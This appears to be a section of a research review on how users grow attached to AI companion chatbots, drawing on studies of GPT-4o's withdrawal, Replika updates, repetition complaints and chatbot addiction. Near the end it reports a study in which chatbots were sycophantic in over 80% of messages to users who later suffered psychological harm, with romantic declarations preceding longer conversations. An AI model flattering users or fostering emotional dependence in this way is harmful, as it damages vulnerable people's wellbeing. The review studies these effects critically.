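*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed reliance on it for practical uses such as creative work. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said having to use a new model was "seriously like meeting a new person".

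These users may have missed GPT-4o's style, its warmth or the continuity of a long relationship. Rui's user still had the same app, but the companion in it no longer seemed to be Rui, which suggests that the model's manner was an essential part of him. Style and continuity are hard to separate in such a case, because the user recognises the companion by its familiar style.

Wu's much larger collection of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 shows the same overlap. A language model assigned up to two reasons to each post. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of the relationship, and 31% mentioned the style or quality of its replies. Only 11% of the posts about style gave no other reason, while 42% also mentioned trust or continuity.

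The percentages cannot show whether style mattered more than warmth, because Wu's style category included empathy as well as naturalness. The timing also made complaints about continuity likely, because when a company has just taken something away, people will write about losing it, whatever first attracted them to it.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that OpenAI's newer models had lost their empathy. They sent the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotional scenarios, including grief, loneliness and thoughts of suicide, and ran each scenario five times. Their company's scoring software rated the models' empathy at 8.73, 8.80 and 8.83 out of 10 on average, which are not significantly different. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against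 9.70).

If those scores are right, users who found the new models cold were reacting to something other than a loss of empathy, perhaps a change in tone or rhythm. But the test could easily have missed a difference in warmth, because a reply can meet a clinical standard for empathy and still sound cold to someone who has used a different model for a year. The researchers also instructed every model to be warm, and all three scored near the top of the scale. The GPT-5 model they tested was the smallest one, not the full version that had replaced GPT-4o.

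Some of the protest was about control. In Lai's collection, posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than other posts to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. A customer may object to losing a product she paid for without being attached to it, so the number of protest posts overstates the number of attached users.

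Wu notes that OpenAI described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. The two models differed in much more than wording, so even if reliance fell, the comparison cannot show whether GPT-5's wording contributed.

ChatGPT's character also became less predictable while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen a different one. Someone confiding in GPT-4o could find its manner changing when they were most upset. About 8% of the posts that Wu could analyse were mainly about this switching or other changes to the model's settings and safety measures, and in many of them users complained that ChatGPT had become more rigid or less capable. According to attachment theory, such inconsistency would make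 a bond more anxious, but the complaints don't show whether it did.

### When a companion seems like someone else

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) argues that people bond with a companion partly because its consistent character lets them predict how it will react. This is close to the rival hypothesis that familiarity strengthens attachment. The paper uses the term "identity discontinuity" for the perception that a companion is no longer the same one.

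They studied a change from February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role play for users everywhere after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Companions that had responded to sexual advances now answered them with lines such as "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had hardly changed over the same weeks of the previous year. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers also read 100 posts their software had classified as sad. Sixty linked the writer's sadness to changes in Replika, and 40 to the feeling of having lost it completely.

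People who were already attached to their companion felt rejected and distressed when it said "Let's change the subject," a stock line that might remind a user she is talking to a machine. Signs that a chatbot is artificial may therefore affect someone who has used an app for a year differently from someone who has just installed it.

We can't tell from the Reddit posts whether users were reacting to the loss of a feature they valued or to a sense that their companion had become someone else. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 320 and 302 users of companion apps, in which they randomly assigned people to imagine different updates. The table shows how strongly people expected to mourn their original companion.

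| Imagined update | Mourning (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, with an option to return to the old version | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold and rejecting | 51 |
| Companion becomes cold and rejecting, with an option to return | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| No change | 14 |
| Better understanding of language | 21 |
| Companion also talks to thousands of people and loves hundreds of them | 40 |

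The loss of warmth had by far the largest effect. This helps explain the reaction to GPT-4o's withdrawal, because users who found its successor cold had a reason to grieve even if they cared little about exact wording.

The better-language update is the one most like removing a chatbot's stock phrases. In that scenario, the companion understood the context of the user's feelings and was better at staying on topic, and people agreed that it was more capable. But they saw it as less like the same companion than one that had not changed, and they expected to mourn the original slightly more. Improving how a chatbot writes may therefore upset some existing users by making the companion less familiar.

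In the first experiment, when the companion behaved exactly as before, mentioning that users could return to the old version raised mourning from 8 to 16. De Freitas and colleagues think the offer may have made people wonder whether something had changed. Part of the reaction to a new model could likewise come from being told that it is new.

Participants only imagined these updates, and people often predict their feelings badly. The experiments also measured the effects of a single change on existing users. If a chatbot had always varied its wording, its users would not experience the variation as a loss. Distress at a sudden change therefore does not show that people would have become less attached to a chatbot that varied its wording from the start.

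### Complaints about repetition

Users clearly dislike repetition, but it is hard to tell how many dislike it enough to leave. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* found about one mention of "scripted" for every ten of its 14,081 Reddit records about Replika. The researchers selected those records by searching about 158,000 posts and comments for words about faults and intimacy, so complaints about scripted replies were probably much rarer across the whole forum. The records also end on 1 January 2021, before companion apps widely used large language models. Replika sometimes fell back on pre-programmed phrases at that time, so "scripted" could be a literal description.

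More recent complaints come from Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented or famous characters. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) analysed 210,840 reviews of the app from May 2023 to September 2025, about a quarter of which gave it one or two stars. Declining AI quality and repetition were a leading theme in the milder negative reviews. This theme also includes other problems, and the paper does not report how many reviews mentioned repetition. Many users evidently preferred an earlier version, since "bring back old c.ai" was one of the most frequent phrases in the reviews.

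Users also complain that companions forget things. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), a study of companion apps, reports that reviewers were frustrated at having to remind a character of what they had already told it. Forgetting can cause repetition, as when some Replika companions kept asking about relatives who had died. Rewording the question would not help a grieving user, who is upset that the companion forgot something important. A better memory would prevent this repetition, but it might also make the companion seem more caring, which could strengthen the bond.

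Replika users reacted similarly to a more complete loss of memory. After an update in December 2020 wiped their companions' history, the number of posts tripled and many users expressed grief. That history had included the users' habits and past, which made their companions predictable in a good way.

Long-term users seem to talk more about such disruptions than they used to. In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026) examined 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people who described romantic relationships with AI companions. Over time, the posts focused less on the pleasures of intimacy and more on technical problems, company rules and effects on the rest of users' lives. The change might reflect events such as Replika's removal of erotic role play, or the arrival of new users, so it does not show that individual relationships changed in the same way.

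None of these studies counted how often people leave an app, edit a reply or request a new one because the chatbot has repeated itself. These responses could have opposite effects on attachment. Someone who leaves the app is no longer at risk from it, but users who edit replies or request new ones might become more involved. Requesting new replies until one pleases them means more time with the chatbot, and is the response most like playing a slot machine. Editing replies, where the app allows it, lets them shape the companion to their own taste.

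### Getting what one wants every time

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive chatbot use. The main attraction was getting exactly what they wanted with very little effort, which the researchers compare to having a genie. This reward is predictable, and people who say they are addicted rarely sound like gamblers waiting for a lucky reply, so these accounts fit poorly with the slot-machine argument.

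The posts do describe variety, mostly in the form of endless new stories. The largest group, with 125 posts, described escapist role play, and some of these users could not resist trying out new plot ideas. Six posts in this group mentioned having several chats at once, often with different versions of the same character, and Shen and colleagues suggest that this variety keeps people interested. But much of the variety comes from the users, who invent the situations and write the prompts, so removing a chatbot's stock phrases would add little to it.

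Some of these users wanted a character to stay recognisable. One had built a chatbot that copied a celebrity's way of speaking almost perfectly, and found it especially hard to deal with once it also had his voice. Varying the chatbot's language more freely could have made it less attractive to this user, because it would have sounded less like the celebrity.

Another 86 posts described emotional attachment to a companion. Among posts that mentioned any symptoms, 66% of those about role play described preoccupation with chatbots, compared with 47% of those about companions. Difficulty managing emotions was more common in the companion posts, at 36% compared with 17% of the role-play posts. An unlimited range of stories may therefore contribute more to constant use than to emotional distress. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers had to assign each post a single main type, although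 posts often fitted both.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots, according to the users or their families. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. The users could therefore expect approval most of the time, and this predictability did not stop them from talking for thousands of messages.

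Messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. These declarations may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to make them. One user asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

A chatbot's machinelike qualities can also be part of its appeal. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. People valued humanlike qualities such as personalised replies, but they also valued constant availability and endless patience, which no human friend could offer. They formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. Reminding such users that they are talking to a machine may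 also remind them that it will never get tired of them. This is a problem for the last link in the hypothesis, that people become less attached to a chatbot when they see it as less like a person.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that software classified as probably written by teenagers. The posts describe guilt, grief and distress over companions the writers knew were artificial. The study attributes the feeling of a mutual relationship to replies that respond to the user, a history that continues across conversations, and a character the user can recognise. Responsive replies vary with what the user writes, but a continuing history and a recognisable character require consistency. A chatbot that became both more responsive and more consistent could therefore strengthen attachment in two ways, and counting its repeated phrases would not reveal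 this.

### The people who do not post

Forums, like interviews with attached users, are a poor place to look for a protective effect of repetition. If repetition makes some people bored with a companion app in the first week, they have little reason to join a community of its users, so studies of that community will miss them.

The people who do post may also be unusual. Contributors to Wu's collection wrote about ten posts each, and Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Lai points out that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit felt closer to Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to the apps and brands they used, which suggests they were more solitary than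 most people.

The studies of addiction and harm have no comparison group. Shen and colleagues read posts by people who considered themselves addicted, and Moore and colleagues read the chat logs of people who had come to harm. Many other people may have received equally agreeable replies, or invented just as many stories, without trouble. Without their conversations to compare, researchers can't tell whether a feature common among harmed users raises the risk of harm or is just common in chatbots.

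People also protest most when a change is sudden and happens on a specific date. The removal of GPT-4o and Replika's update gave users something specific to object to, while a chatbot's stock phrases can change between models with much less notice. None of the studies of long-term users compared people's attachment before and after a change in stock phrases.
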